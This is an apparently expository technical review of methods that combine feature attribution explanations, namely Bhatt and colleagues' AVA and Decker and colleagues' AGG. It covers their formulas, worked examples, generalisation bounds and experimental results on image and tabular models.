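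In the MNIST example, region shrinking must therefore have relied on pixels to which different methods gave scores of opposite sign. This is a questionable way to simplify an explanation, because it can hide a feature that every method scored as important. For example, the mean of the scores ν, ν and −2ν is zero.

### Explaining a case through its neighbours

Bhatt and colleagues also propose Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), which explains a prediction by combining the Shapley values of similar cases in the data. They compare it to a doctor who draws on experience with past patients. An earlier version appeared in Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, which presents AVA as a way to merge feature attribution with methods that trace a prediction back to influential training examples.

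To explain the prediction for x, AVA finds its n nearest neighbours z₁ to zₙ and computes the Shapley values of each. It then averages them, giving closer neighbours more weight:

φ_AVA(x) = [ Σᵢ φ(zᵢ) / ρ(x, zᵢ) ] / [ Σᵢ 1 / ρ(x, zᵢ) ]

Here ρ is the distance between two inputs. In the experiments, it is the largest difference in any single feature. The formula fails if x is itself one of the neighbours, because the distance is then zero.

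Dividing by the sum of inverse distances makes the weights add up to one. The published formula multiplies by this sum instead, which is probably a misprint, since Bhatt and colleagues state that the weights sum to one. For neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1, the inverse distances are 2 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas multiplying gives 6 and 3.

Suppose these two neighbours are loan applicants with Shapley values (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0, 0.4). AVA then gives the applicant being explained (0.5, −0.2, 0.2). These scores sum to 0.5, which is a weighted average of how far the neighbours' approval scores are above the average applicant's, 0.4 and 0.7. But the explained applicant's score is only 0.4 above the average, so AVA's scores don't satisfy completeness for the case they explain. AVA doesn't use that applicant's own Shapley values.

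Bhatt and colleagues prove that the result is still a Shapley value. The Shapley formula is linear in v, the function that gives the model's output for each set of features. If we add two such functions or multiply one by a constant, the Shapley values add or multiply in the same way. So AVA's scores are the Shapley values of the function

v_AVA(S) = Σᵢ ωᵢ v_zᵢ(S)

where ωᵢ is the weight of neighbour i and v_zᵢ is the function for that neighbour.

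This is correct but weak, because any vector (a₁, …, a_d) consists of the Shapley values of some function, namely the one that assigns each set S the sum of its members' aⱼ. It is more useful to know which function the scores belong to, and for AVA it is an average over the neighbours. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) similarly interprets the scores from its own method, Smoothed SHAP, as a summary of a neighbourhood instead of a single case. In one example from the Adult data, a 42-year-old had a high income, but the model gave this a probability of only 0.09. For similar people, the Shapley values were positive for education and negative for age, which the paper treats as a sign that Shapley values are locally unstable. In such a case, an average over neighbours could be misleading about that person.

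### Results for AVA

Bhatt and colleagues compared AVA with ordinary Shapley values on the three tabular datasets. Lower is better on every measure, and the numbers after ± show the spread.

| Measure | Method | Adult | Iris | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | Shapley | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.25 | 0.47 ± 0.12 |
| | AVA | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.18 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Shapley | 0.68 ± 0.13 | 1.20 ± 0.36 | 0.83 ± 0.17 |
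| | AVA | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 1.18 ± 0.28 | 0.72 ± 0.22 |
| Complexity | Shapley | 1.94 ± 0.26 | 1.36 ± 0.36 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| | AVA | 1.93 ± 0.24 | 1.24 ± 0.32 | 2.61 ± 0.29 |

AVA reduced average sensitivity by 34% to 56%. Maximum sensitivity also fell on all three datasets, but the difference on Iris is tiny compared with the spread. The absolute values are hard to interpret because Shapley values on MIMIC have an average sensitivity of 0.47 here but 0.005 in the paper's comparison of single methods. Neighbourhood size would not explain the gap, since that comparison used a smaller neighbourhood and Bhatt and colleagues found that sensitivity falls as the neighbourhood grows.

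Complexity fell slightly on Iris, hardly changed on Adult and rose on MIMIC, where the explanation went from the equivalent of about 10 equally important features to about 14. By the concavity argument, we would expect a rise when neighbours rely on different features and few signs cancel. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that AVA gives simpler explanations when there are few features, but this doesn't fit their own numbers well, because they list fewer features for MIMIC (17) than for Adult (38).

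They also didn't test whether AVA's scores are faithful to the model. A method that takes its scores from other cases could be stable and still miss what is unusual about the case being explained.

### Why Proposition 1 does not apply to AVA

Bhatt and colleagues argue that AVA must be less sensitive than ordinary Shapley values because it is a convex combination, but Proposition 1 assumes that the weights stay fixed while the base attributions change with the input. In AVA, the weights and the choice of neighbours depend on the input x, but each neighbour's Shapley values don't. If the weights were fixed too, AVA would return the same vector for every x and have a sensitivity of zero.

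AVA can be much more sensitive than Shapley values. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and that the Shapley values at position x are (1 − x, x). The data contains two points, at 0 and 1, with Shapley values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, the Shapley values change by only 0.03. If AVA uses one neighbour, it switches from the first point to the second over the same interval, and its scores change by 1.41.

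Using more neighbours makes such jumps smaller, because nearby inputs then share most of their neighbours. This probably explains the lower sensitivity in the experiments. The experiments covered three datasets, and the proposition does not guarantee the same result on others.

### Optimising more than one criterion

On MIMIC, AVA improved stability at the cost of simplicity. Bhatt and colleagues handle only one criterion at a time and leave combinations of criteria to future work. On their conference poster, they suggest minimising

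average sensitivity + λ · complexity

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. They don't test this. For a weighted sum it could be hard to optimise, because sensitivity is convex in the weights but complexity isn't, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. The two terms can also pull in different directions. If all scores are non-negative, complexity alone is lowest when the simplest method gets all the weight, while sensitivity is often lowest for a mixture.

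*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) avoids this optimisation. It scores each explanation on criteria such as fidelity, stability and complexity, and uses the scores as weights when merging the explanations' feature rankings.

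## How Decker and colleagues compute the best weights

Unlike Bhatt and colleagues, Decker and colleagues choose new weights for every prediction and can optimise several criteria together. Their method, AGG, works for criteria that average a squared error. Finding the best convex combination for these criteria is a quadratic programme, because the quantity to minimise consists of squares and products of the weights, and the constraints on the weights are linear.

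### From base attributions to weights

With infidelity as the criterion, AGG explains the prediction for one input x in six steps:

1. Run k attribution methods on x. Take absolute values and divide each attribution by its largest score, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1.
2. Draw m random perturbations of x. Decker and colleagues use 50, each of which replaces a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy.
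3. For each perturbation, run the model and record how far its output falls. Use each base attribution to predict this fall, and record the error.
4. Build a matrix M with k rows and k columns. The entry in row i and column l is method i's error times method l's error, averaged over the perturbations.
5. Find the weights that minimise ωᵀMω = Σᵢ Σₗ ωᵢωₗMᵢₗ, subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to one.
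6. Return the combined attribution Σ ωᵢφⁱ.

The diagonal of M contains each method's infidelity. The entry for two different methods is positive if they tend to err in the same direction and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions, in which case mixing them cancels part of the error.

The loan applicant's base attributions were (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the actual falls in the approval score were 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. If we skip the rescaling in step 1, the first attribution's errors are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the second's are −0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The diagonal entries of M are therefore 0.0067 and 0.0467, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.0133. The best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give the combined attribution (0.5, −0.35, 0.15). Its infidelity is 0.0017, compared with 0.0067 for both the first attribution alone and the plain mean.

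With two methods, no software is necessary. Let a be the smaller diagonal entry, b the larger and c the entry for the pair. If c is less than a, the best weight on the better method is

ω₁ = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

Otherwise the better method gets all the weight. The condition for when mixing improves stability has the same form.

M stays small however large the input is. For seven methods it has 49 entries, whether the input is a loan application with three features or an image with 50,000 pixels. The weights are also easier to estimate than the scores would be directly. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity and derived a formula for the attribution that minimises it, without using base attributions. But that formula has a score to determine for every feature, and 50 perturbations of a 50,000-pixel image leave most of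 the scores undetermined. AGG with seven methods has only six numbers to determine, since the seventh weight follows from the others.

### Generalised L2 metrics

Decker and colleagues define a class of criteria for which this procedure works. A generalised L2 metric has the form

Q(φ) = E ‖γ₁φ − γ₂‖²

where γ₁ is a matrix with g rows and d columns, γ₂ is a vector of g numbers, and E is the average over random draws of both. The matrix γ₁ extracts some information from the attribution, and γ₂ is the value that this information should have. Lower is better. For infidelity, γ₁ is the perturbation Iᵀ and γ₂ is the fall f(x) − f(x − I), so g is 1 and the metric compares a single predicted number with a single actual one.

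To see why such a metric leads to a quadratic programme, write the error of base attribution i as γ₁φⁱ − γ₂. The weights add up to one, so γ₂ = Σ ωᵢγ₂, and the error of the combination is

γ₁φ^ω − γ₂ = Σᵢ ωᵢ(γ₁φⁱ − γ₂)

Here φ^ω is the combined attribution, so its error is the weighted sum of the base attributions' errors. If we put those errors side by side as the columns of a matrix Γ, the combined error is Γω, its squared length is ωᵀΓᵀΓω, and the average squared length over all draws is ωᵀMω, with M = E[ΓᵀΓ]. This average can't be negative for any ω, so the function is convex and any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum. The best weights may not be unique, though. If two methods return the same attribution, splitting their total weight differently between them doesn't change the combination.

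Faithfulness correlation and maximum sensitivity don't fit this form, because neither is an average squared error. Decker and colleagues use them only to test the finished attributions.

Infidelity also needs a correction for scale. After step 1, the largest score in every heatmap is 1, and the scores in a masked area of 10,000 pixels may add up to hundreds or thousands while the model's output changes by only a few units. Minimising the raw squared error would then favour whichever heatmap had the smallest total, almost regardless of where its scores were. Yeh and colleagues' code deals with this by multiplying the predictions by a factor β. Captum's *Metrics*, a documentation page for a library of attribution methods, gives it as

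β = E[Iᵀφ(x) · (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(Iᵀφ(x))²]

β is the factor that makes the predictions fit best. In the loan example, dividing the first attribution by its largest score raised its infidelity from 0.007 to 0.097. With β, the original and the divided attribution both have an infidelity of 0.005.

Decker and colleagues say they use this normalisation too, although it doesn't appear in their formula for fitting the weights. It complicates the theory because β depends on the attribution, so normalised infidelity is not a generalised L2 metric. But as long as β is positive, we can keep the problem convex by absorbing β into the weights. We find the non-negative weights that minimise ordinary infidelity, without requiring them to add up to one, and then divide them by their sum.

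### The robust, faithful and joint versions

AGG can optimise several generalised L2 metrics at once, because a sum of quadratic functions is again quadratic. If metric j has the matrix Mⱼ and the priority λⱼ, the programme minimises

ωᵀ(λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + …)ω

Decker and colleagues allow any numbers as priorities, but they should be non-negative, since subtracting a metric can make the problem non-convex.

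Decker and colleagues test three versions. AGG_faith minimises infidelity. AGG_robust minimises average sensitivity, which they estimate by adding random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the input. AGG_opt, their recommended default, minimises the sum of the two. AGG_robust and AGG_opt are much slower because every attribution method has to run again on every noisy copy of the input. With seven methods and 50 copies, one explanation requires 350 extra attributions.

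AGG_opt needs the two metrics to be on a comparable scale, so Decker and colleagues divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As a result, the balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on which methods are in the set. For example, if two methods have infidelities of 2 and 1 and sensitivities of 1 and 2, with unrelated errors so that all other entries are zero, AGG_opt gives them equal weight. Adding a third method with an infidelity of 2 and a sensitivity of 100 makes the norm of the sensitivity matrix much larger, so the difference in sensitivity between the first two methods hardly counts. The more faithful of the two then gets almost twice as much weight as the more stable one. Removing very unstable methods beforehand would avoid this.

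The single-criterion versions also have problems. For example, if a base method returns nearly the same heatmap for every image, its sensitivity is close to zero, and AGG_robust will give it nearly all the weight.

AGG_faith depends on the choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues prove that different perturbations make different existing methods optimal. If the perturbation changes one feature by a tiny amount, the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity. If it removes one feature at a time, the optimal scores multiplied by the input are those of occlusion, which scores each feature by how far the output falls without it. If it removes sets of features with certain probabilities, the optimal scores multiplied by the input are the Shapley values. A large weight on one method in AGG_faith therefore partly reflects how well that method matches the blurred patches that Decker and colleagues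 chose as perturbations.

### Why the combination beats the weighted average

Theorem 4.2 of the paper gives the quality of a combination exactly:

Q(φ^ω) = Σᵢ ωᵢQ(φⁱ) − E Σᵢ ωᵢ‖γ₁(φⁱ − φ^ω)‖²

The first term on the right is the weighted average of the base attributions' losses. The second, which we can call the diversity term, measures through γ₁ how much the base attributions differ from the combination. It is never negative, so the combination's loss is never higher than the weighted average.

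The proof takes a few lines. For one draw of γ₁ and γ₂, let eᵢ be the error of base attribution i and let e be the error of the combination. Writing each eᵢ as e + (eᵢ − e) and expanding the square gives

Σᵢ ωᵢ‖eᵢ‖² = ‖e‖² + 2eᵀ Σᵢ ωᵢ(eᵢ − e) + Σᵢ ωᵢ‖eᵢ − e‖²

The middle term is zero because e is the weighted average of the eᵢ. γ₂ cancels in the last term, leaving eᵢ − e = γ₁(φⁱ − φ^ω). Averaging over all draws and rearranging gives the theorem. The paper's proof has two sign errors in an intermediate line, but its result is correct. With equal weights, a fixed target and a γ₁ that leaves the attribution unchanged, the theorem reduces to the identity that Rieger and Hansen used for the plain mean.

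An example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the target is (3, 1, 2), the base attributions are (4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), and the loss is the squared distance to the target. The errors are (1, 0, −2) and (−1, 1, −2), so the losses are 5 and 6.

| Weight on the first attribution | Weighted average loss | Diversity term | Loss of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 1.05 | 4.65 |
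| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The best convex weight on the first attribution is 0.6. It gives the combination (3.2, 1.4, 0) and a loss of 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2, which is lower than either attribution's own loss. The formula for two methods gives the same weight, since the product of the two errors is 3 and (6 − 3)/(5 + 6 − 6) = 0.6. The plain mean's loss is almost as low, at 4.25. Most of the remaining loss comes from the third feature, which both attributions score as zero.

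As with Bhatt and colleagues' bound, the optimisation guarantees that the weighted sum does at least as well as the best single method, but only on the perturbations used to choose the weights.

Decker and colleagues relate their theorem to a result about ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the squared error of an ensemble of neural networks equals the weighted average error of its members minus their "ambiguity", the spread of their predictions around the ensemble's prediction. They required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and proposed finding the best weights by quadratic optimisation. In their test, five small networks learned to approximate a square wave, and optimised weights gave a lower error than equal weights. AGG applies the same mathematics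 to attributions, replacing the prediction with γ₁φ and the correct answer with γ₂.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived a condition for the best weights that is also useful for AGG. For every method with a positive weight, the method's own loss minus its squared distance from the combination must equal the combination's loss. In the example, the squared distances are 0.8 and 1.8, and 5 − 0.8 = 6 − 1.8 = 4.2. Another method gets some weight if its difference is below the current loss. The attribution (0, 0, 4) has a loss of 14, much worse than the other two, but its squared distance from the combination is 28.2. Since 14 − 28.2 is far below 4.2, adding it would reduce the loss.

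However, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn against maximising diversity, because it must be balanced against the members' own errors. In the table, the diversity term is largest at a weight of 0.5, but the loss is lowest at 0.6, because the first attribution is better. If we replace the second attribution with (9, 1, 0), equal weights give a diversity term of 6.25, five times as high as before, but the loss rises from 4.25 to 16.25. The new attribution errs in the same direction as the first, but further, so its best weight is zero.

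Wood and colleagues also note that researchers often wrongly cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result as the reason all ensembles work. The result requires squared error and an arithmetic mean. Theorem 4.2 is similarly restricted to weighted sums judged by a generalised L2 metric, so it doesn't apply to medians, votes over rankings or faithfulness correlation.

### Average sensitivity has a moving target

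Decker and colleagues present average sensitivity as a generalised L2 metric in which γ₁ leaves the attribution unchanged and γ₂ is φ(x + ε), the attribution of the slightly perturbed input. This works for a single attribution method, but for a combination the target is the combined attribution at x + ε, which changes with the weights. In the derivation above, all the base attributions had the same γ₂, but here each has its own.

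The quadratic programme survives this. Let Δⁱ = φⁱ(x) − φⁱ(x + ε) be the change in base attribution i. The combination changes by Σ ωᵢΔⁱ, so we can use the changes as the columns of Γ and proceed as before. Decker and colleagues' formula for fitting the weights does measure the change in the combined attribution. But the gain in Theorem 4.2 becomes

E Σᵢ ωᵢ‖Δⁱ − Δ^ω‖²

where Δ^ω is the change in the combination. The gain depends on how differently the base attributions change under perturbation, and it doesn't matter how different they look.

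Suppose two methods return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and both change by (0.05, 0) when we perturb the input. Each has a squared change of 0.0025. Their mean also changes by (0.05, 0), so averaging doesn't reduce sensitivity, even though the methods rank the features in opposite orders. The formula as printed in the theorem would give a reduction of 0.32 and therefore a negative sensitivity, which is impossible for an average of squared distances. Conversely, suppose both methods return (0.5, 0.5) at x, but one changes by (0.1, 0) and the other by (−0.1, 0) when we perturb the input. Their mean then doesn't change at all, even though their attributions at x are identical.

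When choosing base methods for AGG_robust, it is better to perturb a few inputs and check whether the changes in the methods' heatmaps are correlated than to compare the heatmaps themselves. Two methods that highlight different objects won't necessarily stabilise each other.

The objective also leaves out any change in the combined attribution that comes from recomputing the weights at x + ε. If the base attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at both x and x + ε, their sensitivity is zero. But if the weights change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the combined attribution changes by the same amount.

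### The generalisation bound

AGG estimates M from a sample of perturbations, so it might choose weights that fit those perturbations well but do worse on others. Theorem 4.3 limits this risk. Let ω̂ be the weights fitted on m samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Q(φ^ω̂) − min Q(φ^ω) ≤ C · √(4 ln(16k/δ) / m)

where the minimum is over all convex weights. The excess loss thus shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, and four times as many samples halve the bound. The number of methods has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. Going from 7 methods to 14 raises the bound by about 4% if C stays the same.

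The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random plus and minus signs. A family that can match random signs can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Decker and colleagues start from a textbook theorem that bounds the excess loss by twice this complexity plus a term that allows for an unrepresentative sample. They then apply an inequality from *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016) to get from the squared error to the weighted sums inside it. With convex weights, a weighted sum can't exceed the largest value it combines, so they only have to consider the k base attributions, which is why the bound contains the logarithm of k.

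The constant in the proof is

C = max{4c₁√(2g·c₂), 5c₂}

Here c₁ is a limit on the size of γ₁, and c₂ is the largest loss that any base attribution can have on a single draw. By the same argument as in Theorem 4.2, no convex combination can have a loss above c₂ either. Since losses are never negative, the excess loss is already at most c₂, so the bound is informative only if it is smaller than c₂.

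For the experiments, k is 7 and m is 50. With δ = 0.05, ln(16k/δ) = ln 2240 ≈ 7.71, and the square root is √(30.9/50) ≈ 0.79. Since C is at least 5c₂, the bound is at least 3.9c₂, almost four times the largest possible loss. To get it below c₂ we need

m > 25 · 30.9 ≈ 770

samples, and that only rules out the worst conceivable result. Guaranteeing an excess loss of at most a tenth of c₂ would take about 77,000.

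These figures assume that 5c₂ is the larger of the two expressions in C. For infidelity without the factor β, c₁ is the number of pixels in the mask. If no prediction error exceeds a tenth of that number, C is about 57c₂, and the bound is uninformative below roughly 99,000 samples. Tightening the last step in the proof wouldn't make the bound informative at m = 50, because the term that allows for an unlucky sample is 2.25c₂ by itself.

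Fifty perturbations may still be enough, since the bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution of errors, and fitting six free numbers to 50 samples is not especially demanding. But the evidence that they are enough has to come from tests on new perturbations. Decker and colleagues fit the weights on 50 perturbations and evaluate the combined attribution on 200 others.

### Alignment, randomisation and complexity

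In an appendix, Decker and colleagues argue that three further kinds of criteria are generalised L2 metrics. They are right about alignment, which compares an attribution with what people expect it to show. If γ₂ is a fixed, desired heatmap, the metric is the squared distance to it, as in the example with the target (3, 1, 2). Another version penalises scores outside a region of interest, such as the box around the object in a photograph. It sets the scores inside the region to zero and measures the squared length of what is left, which is also a fixed quadratic function. Choosing weights for alignment is risky, though, because if a network recognises dogs by a watermark in the corner, the weights would favour the methods that hide this.

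The randomisation check is different. It tests whether an attribution depends on the model by replacing some of the model's parameters with random ones. A good attribution should change a lot, so Decker and colleagues put a minus sign in front:

Q(φ) = −E‖φ_θ(x) − φ_θ̃(x)‖²

where θ are the trained parameters and θ̃ the randomised ones. This can't be a generalised L2 metric, because an average of squared lengths is never negative. The minus sign also turns the convex function into a concave one, whose lowest value over convex weights is always at a corner, where a single method has all the weight. Combining methods therefore can't improve on the best of them. The diversity term changes sign as well and becomes a loss. If randomising the model changes one attribution by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), both have a Q of −1, but their mean changes by (0.5, 0.5) and has a Q of only −0.5.

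If we add this criterion to infidelity or sensitivity, the total may be neither convex nor concave, depending on the priorities. Decker and colleagues use cvxpy, a solver for convex problems. With only seven methods, we could still find the best weights by checking each of the 127 possible subsets of methods for a minimum, but this becomes impractical for large sets because every additional method doubles the number of subsets.

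For complexity, they use a truncated squared length, Q(φ) = ‖min{φ, t}‖², which caps every score at a threshold t before squaring. A feature with a score above t adds t² however large the score is, and a feature with a score near zero adds almost nothing. To write this in the standard form, they let γ₁ keep the scores below t and remove the others, while γ₂ supplies t for each one removed. But γ₁ and γ₂ depend on which scores in the combined attribution are below t, and this can change with the weights, so the programme has no fixed matrix M to use.

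Theorem 4.2 fails for the same reason. With t = 0.1, the attributions (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) each have a complexity of 0.01. Their mean, (0.1, 0.1), has a complexity of 0.02. The theorem's upper limit is the weighted average of the two complexities, which is only 0.01. Entropy rises in this example too.

Below the threshold, however, spreading a small score over more features lowers the metric, even though it would raise complexity as measured by entropy. For example, the attributions (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) each have a complexity of 0.0025, while their mean, (0.025, 0.025), has a complexity of 0.00125.

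## What the optimised weights achieved in experiments

Decker and colleagues tested AGG on image classifiers, mainly using ImageNet photographs. They measured robustness in one experiment and faithfulness in another, each on five networks with 500 random images per network. For every image, they fitted the weights on 50 perturbations and tested them on 200 new ones. They compared AGG with the single methods, the plain mean, and Rieger and Hansen's variant, which divides the mean by the methods' disagreement at each pixel. That variant scored within 5% of the plain mean on both optimised metrics, so the tables below leave it out.

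### Robustness

The robustness experiment combined seven gradient-based methods: saliency, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation doesn't suit the MLPMixer network, so the combination for that network used only the other six. The table shows average sensitivity, where lower is better.

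| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | AGG_robust | AGG_opt | AGG_faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.456 | 0.644 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.535 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.427 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.536 | 0.792 |
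| MLPMixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.483 | 0.696 |

AGG_robust was the most stable method on all five networks, with a sensitivity 15% to 32% below that of the best single method. It also had the lowest maximum sensitivity on every network, although it doesn't optimise that metric.

The scores may leave out the instability caused by refitting the weights. Decker and colleagues don't say whether they refitted the weights for each of the 200 perturbed copies of an image. At about 23 seconds per fit, doing this for all 500 images on VGG16 would have taken one graphics card 26 days, so they probably kept the weights fixed. If so, AGG could be less stable in use than its scores in the table indicate.

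### Faithfulness

The faithfulness experiment used a different set of seven methods: Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients at points between random baselines and the input), GradCAM, and the GradCAM variants GradCAM++ and EigenCAM. Two of the networks, DeiT and SwinT, are transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. The table shows infidelity, where lower is again better. Infidelity depends on the scale of a network's outputs, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

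| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | AGG_faith | AGG_opt | AGG_robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.514 | 2.678 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.729 | 2.956 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (GradCAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.467 | 0.483 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (GradCAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.407 |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.341 | 0.366 |

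AGG_faith reduced infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method, a smaller gain than for robustness. The plain mean never beat the best single method on infidelity.

AGG_faith also had the highest faithfulness correlation on every network. The increase over the best single method was largest on the transformers (from 0.311 to 0.372 on DeiT) and smallest on MobileNetV2 (from 0.319 to 0.325). Decker and colleagues report no standard errors for these averages, so the MobileNetV2 difference could be noise. The correlations are modest, since even at the highest, 0.481 on ResNet18, the summed scores account for only about 23% of the variation in how far the output falls.

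In these tests, the weights fitted on 50 perturbations beat the alternatives on new perturbations, although the generalisation bound couldn't show that 50 are enough. The paper doesn't compare the loss on the fitting sample with the loss on a new sample, so we don't know how much better the weights would have been with more samples.

### The trade-off between the two

Optimising for faithfulness alone (AGG_faith) made the explanation less stable than the plain mean on four of the five networks, and more stable only on ResNet18. On VGG16, for example, its sensitivity was 0.644, worse than the mean's 0.596. Optimising for robustness (AGG_robust) made the explanation slightly less faithful than the plain mean on the three convolutional networks, but more faithful on the two transformers.

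AGG_opt came between the two specialised versions on every network in both tables, and it beat the plain mean and the best single method each time. On VGG16, it achieved about four fifths of AGG_robust's improvement over the mean. On ResNet18, it achieved about three fifths of AGG_faith's improvement in infidelity, and on DeiT nearly all of it. But on all three convolutional networks, at least one single method had a higher faithfulness correlation than AGG_opt, though on ResNet18 the difference was only 0.459 to 0.458.

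### Metrics that the weights did not optimise

Decker and colleagues also scored the attributions for ResNet18 on metrics not used to fit the weights. One was relative input stability, which compares the change in the attribution with the change in the input. Of its two variants, one uses the change in the network's internal activations instead, and the other uses the change in its output probabilities. They also tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with zeros or the image's mean colour instead of a blurred copy.

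The last test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), deletes the highest-scoring pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and measures the change in the network's confidence in the correct class. A larger drop suggests that the attribution gave high scores to pixels the network relies on.

| Metric | Better | Best single method | Plain mean | AGG_robust | AGG_opt | AGG_faith |
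|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Lower | 3.61 | 5.33 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 5.73 |
| Infidelity, pixels set to zero | Lower | 3.14 | 3.16 | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| Infidelity, pixels set to mean colour | Lower | 3.10 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Faithfulness correlation, pixels set to zero | Higher | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| ROAD, top 10% of pixels removed | Lower | −3.09 | −2.21 | −3.36 | −3.30 | −2.66 |
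| ROAD, average from 10% to 90% | Lower | −9.84 | −9.57 | −10.37 | −10.25 | −9.50 |

A version of AGG came first in every row. The infidelity results show that the weights weren't tuned only to blurring, which is reassuring because the choice of filler affects how single methods rank. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than Integrated Gradients with blurring (2.92 against 3.37) but higher infidelity with zeros (3.61 against 3.14).

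But most of these metrics are closely related to those that AGG optimises. Relative stability is a rescaled form of sensitivity, and the new infidelity scores change only the filler. ROAD is the most independent test, because it uses only the order of the pixels and removes the top ones instead of random areas. It is meant to measure faithfulness, yet AGG_faith did worse on it than AGG_robust and, averaged over all levels of removal, slightly worse than the plain mean. AGG_robust may have done better because weights that favour stability could have favoured Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad, which were the two most stable single methods on ResNet18 and also the two best on ROAD. In another set of methods, the most stable ones might not do best on ROAD.

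None of the experiments used a model whose reasoning was known in advance, so they can't show whether AGG identifies the features that a model relies on. Nobody used the explanations to do a task either, such as finding a fault in a model. Decker and colleagues show seven example images and call AGG_opt's heatmaps "visually more intuitive and convincing", but a convincing heatmap can still misrepresent the network. There is also a separate dispute about whether the metrics are valid.

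### Small photographs and medical images

To check that the results weren't specific to ImageNet, Decker and colleagues repeated the main tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and on three sets of medical images showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. They used ResNet18, 500 images per dataset and six gradient-based methods.

| Dataset | Infidelity: best single | AGG_opt | AGG_faith | Sensitivity: best single | AGG_opt | AGG_robust |
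|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 3.607 | 3.538 | 3.342 | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.491 |
| BloodMNIST | 11.60 | 11.80 | 10.66 | 0.449 | 0.343 | 0.339 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.321 | 0.322 | 0.281 | 0.390 | 0.411 | 0.389 |
| PathMNIST | 5.145 | 5.135 | 4.850 | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.439 |

AGG_faith again had the lowest infidelity on every dataset, 6% to 12% below the best single method. On the tissue samples, it raised the faithfulness correlation from 0.190 to 0.286. AGG_robust clearly improved stability on three datasets, but on the skin lesions it only matched VarGrad.

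The recommended default, AGG_opt, was less reliable here than on ImageNet. It did worse than the best single method in three of the eight comparisons (infidelity on BloodMNIST and both metrics on DermaMNIST). But the best single method differed between datasets and metrics, so a user would have had to know in advance which one to choose. AGG_opt beat the plain mean in all eight comparisons.

### How much the weights vary

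The weights from AGG_opt varied widely between images, and for many methods they covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The methods given the most weight also differed between networks, so weights that suit one network may not suit another. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well, and as a reason to fit the weights each time.

However, a wide spread doesn't prove that one fixed weighting would perform much worse. If two methods make nearly the same errors, the best weights can change a lot while the loss hardly changes. For example, if their infidelities are 1.00 and 1.02 and the average product of their errors is 0.99, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a loss of 0.9975. Swapping the weights raises the loss to 1.0075, only 1% more. Several of the base methods, such as GradCAM and GradCAM++, are similar enough for this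 to matter.

Two further baselines would have shown where the improvement comes from. One is a single set of optimised weights for all images, as Bhatt and colleagues proposed. The other is the best single method for each image, picked using the same 50 perturbations. If this second baseline did almost as well as AGG, most of the benefit would come from avoiding bad attributions rather than from mixing good ones. Decker and colleagues see both effects in their examples. In some images, AGG_opt combines methods that highlight different parts of an object, and in others it gives no weight to heatmaps that seem to have failed.

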